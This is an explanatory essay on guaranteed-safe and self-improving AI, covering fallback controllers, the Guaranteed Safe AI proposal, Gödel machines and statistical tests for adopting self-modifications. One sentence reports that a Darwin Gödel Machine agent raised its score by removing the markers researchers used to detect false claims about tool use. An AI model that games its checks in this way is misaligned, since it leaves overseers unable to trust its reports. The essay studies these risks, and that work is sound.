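An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its simple reserve controller has to be able to fly it. Engineers have to find a set of states from which this controller can always keep the aircraft safe, and the system has to switch to it before the aircraft leaves that set. The benchmark for simple physical systems tests proofs of this kind.

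The main drawback is that the robot can do less. It brakes for obstacles that the network could have steered around, and it can't get through a crowded corridor. Reducing its top speed to 2 metres per second would shrink the braking zone from 6 metres to 2, so the designer can give up speed to let the robot work in tighter spaces.

The design is harder to apply to a chatbot. Refusing to answer is a simple reserve action, but no sensor measures whether an answer will mislead its reader.

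### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their version, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

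For example, suppose a pump gives a patient a painkiller, and the specification is that the amount in the blood must never exceed 100 units. The world model is that the body removes at least 10 per cent every hour, and the pump can add at most 10 units per hour. If the amount is 100 or less now, then after an hour it is at most 90 + 10 = 100. By repeating this step, the verifier can prove that the limit always holds, even if an unpredictable AI system controls the pump.

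The British government's research agency ARIA has funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach. Of the approach's three parts, the verifier had advanced the most by the end of 2026, because AI models could write long proofs for a computer to check. But a proof about a hospital or an economy needs an exact description of it, which faster proof-writing doesn't provide.

The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is right. Wang made this point in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. He argued that using logic or probability theory in a design wouldn't make it provably safe, because only theorems within those theories can have "proved correctness", not conclusions about the real world.

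In the pump example, if a patient with kidney disease removes only 5 per cent of the drug per hour, the amount in the body can rise towards 200 units, and the proof does not cover this case. The designer can allow for such patients by assuming 5 per cent for everyone and limiting the pump to 5 units per hour. But then a patient who removes 10 per cent can never have more than 50 units for long, which may not be enough to relieve the pain.

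This objection rules out an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one is still useful. Engineers can test one assumption about how fast the body removes a drug much more thoroughly than they can test everything an AI system might do. They can also measure the drug level in the blood and stop the pump if it rises faster than the model allows. This approach works best when safety depends on a few measurable quantities. Nobody knows which quantities those would be for an AI system that advises a government.

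### Self-improvement with and without proof

If a program can rewrite itself, a guarantee about its current version may not apply to later ones. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. One part of its initial software interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a measure of success called utility, which accounts for the time used.

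The machine makes a change when it has proved that

expected utility of making the change now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

The option of leaving the code unchanged includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later. If the axioms are consistent, a change that passes this test is therefore better than waiting for an alternative. For example, if the machine's robot has no food at eight o'clock and the shops close at 8:30, it may be easy to prove that leaving for the shops now is better than working out a perfect route.

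The machine's exact behaviour remains largely undetermined, because it may rewrite any of its code, including the proof search. It can also change its measure of success if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the proofs the machine needs, because they can concern particular changes over a limited lifetime.

One drawback is that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, however good it is. Another is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial search runs many small proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 100 instructions, a program of ten instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time. Even if it needs only one second to write the proof, it may take about three trillion years to get that second of running time. The machine could speed up its own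 search, but first it would have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, concluded that most changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent with one language model and confuse an agent with another. They replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the software around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

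After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also helped a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0 per cent with the original software and 59.5 per cent with the improved version. Keeping weaker versions was useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

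One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), later systems scored 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but they used different language models, so the better methods may not account for all the gain.

Zhang and colleagues gave up proof, so they can't be sure that a new version is better. Scores on small tests are noisy. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will typically score between 37 and 63 per cent on a random set of 60. The tests also measure only coding, and Zhang and colleagues warned that changes which raise the score might introduce security weaknesses or unwanted behaviour. In a separate experiment on reducing false claims about using tools, one agent improved its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

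The design still guaranteed that every agent ran in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, and that no agent could change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

Statistical tests offer a compromise between proof and a simple comparison of scores. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that a system ever adopts a change that doesn't improve it. If the total limit is 5 per cent, the test for the kth candidate may have an error probability of

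5% / (k × (k + 1))

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first candidate, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent for any number of candidates.

The guarantee requires a lot of testing. By a formula in the paper, a first candidate that is 10 percentage points better needs about 2,000 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of acceptance. A first candidate that is only 2 points better needs about 51,000, and a tenth candidate with the same improvement needs about 82,000. In a real training run, the first candidate passed easily. The second had seemed 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in 25,000 new comparisons, so the system rejected it.

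Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. When the program used a quick check of eight examples, 76.5 per cent of runs adopted at least one change that didn't help. With the statistical test, none did, but the program needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed each test a 5 per cent error rate, also prevented all the mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons. When the calculation had to be ten times more precise, there were no mistakes even with the quick check, so the extra testing had no benefit.

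*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes TRUST, a method that gives a weaker guarantee in return for more progress. It limits the expected share of adopted changes that make the system worse by more than a chosen margin. When agents adopted every change that raised their test score, an average of 45.6 per cent of the adopted changes made them worse. With TRUST, this fell to 2.8 per cent, and the agents also improved more overall than with the other statistical methods tested. The guarantee assumes that reusing the same test questions inflates the scores by no more than a set amount, which the designer has to estimate.

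In both methods, the system must not be able to alter the test, because otherwise it could make any change pass.

GOLEM, the design that Goertzel was unsure anyone could build, also separates a machine's goals from the parts that change. It searches for better versions of its own program, estimates how well each would achieve the original goals, and switches only if the new version's estimate is higher than the current one's. But predicting what a more capable program will do takes a great deal of computation. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said most of his work went into the more practical problem of reaching human-level intelligence with the computing power available.

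### Whether a guaranteed system can be intelligent

The ACAS Xu networks fit Wang's claim that a system fixed enough to be guaranteed safe would not be intelligent. They never learn anything new, and changing a single parameter would require a new proof.

A model that writes proofs for Lean can learn from its failures and try methods that nobody foresaw, and its developers can retrain it every day. As long as the checker stays the same, no false proof will pass. This combination of model and checker has solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, so it is hard to argue that the guarantee prevents intelligence. The network that steers the delivery robot can also keep learning, provided that it can't alter the monitor or the brakes.

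The Gödel machine is an even more direct counterexample in theory, because it can rewrite all of its software and still have a guarantee. It is impractical because finding proofs takes too much computation, which supports the argument from resource constraints more than it supports Wang's definition of intelligence.

Wang's claim is more convincing if "safety" means that a system will do no harm of any kind. Every guarantee described here covers a property that somebody specified, and an open system will meet situations that nobody foresaw. For example, the guarantee that the delivery robot will never run into a stationary obstacle does not prevent it from stopping in front of a fire exit.
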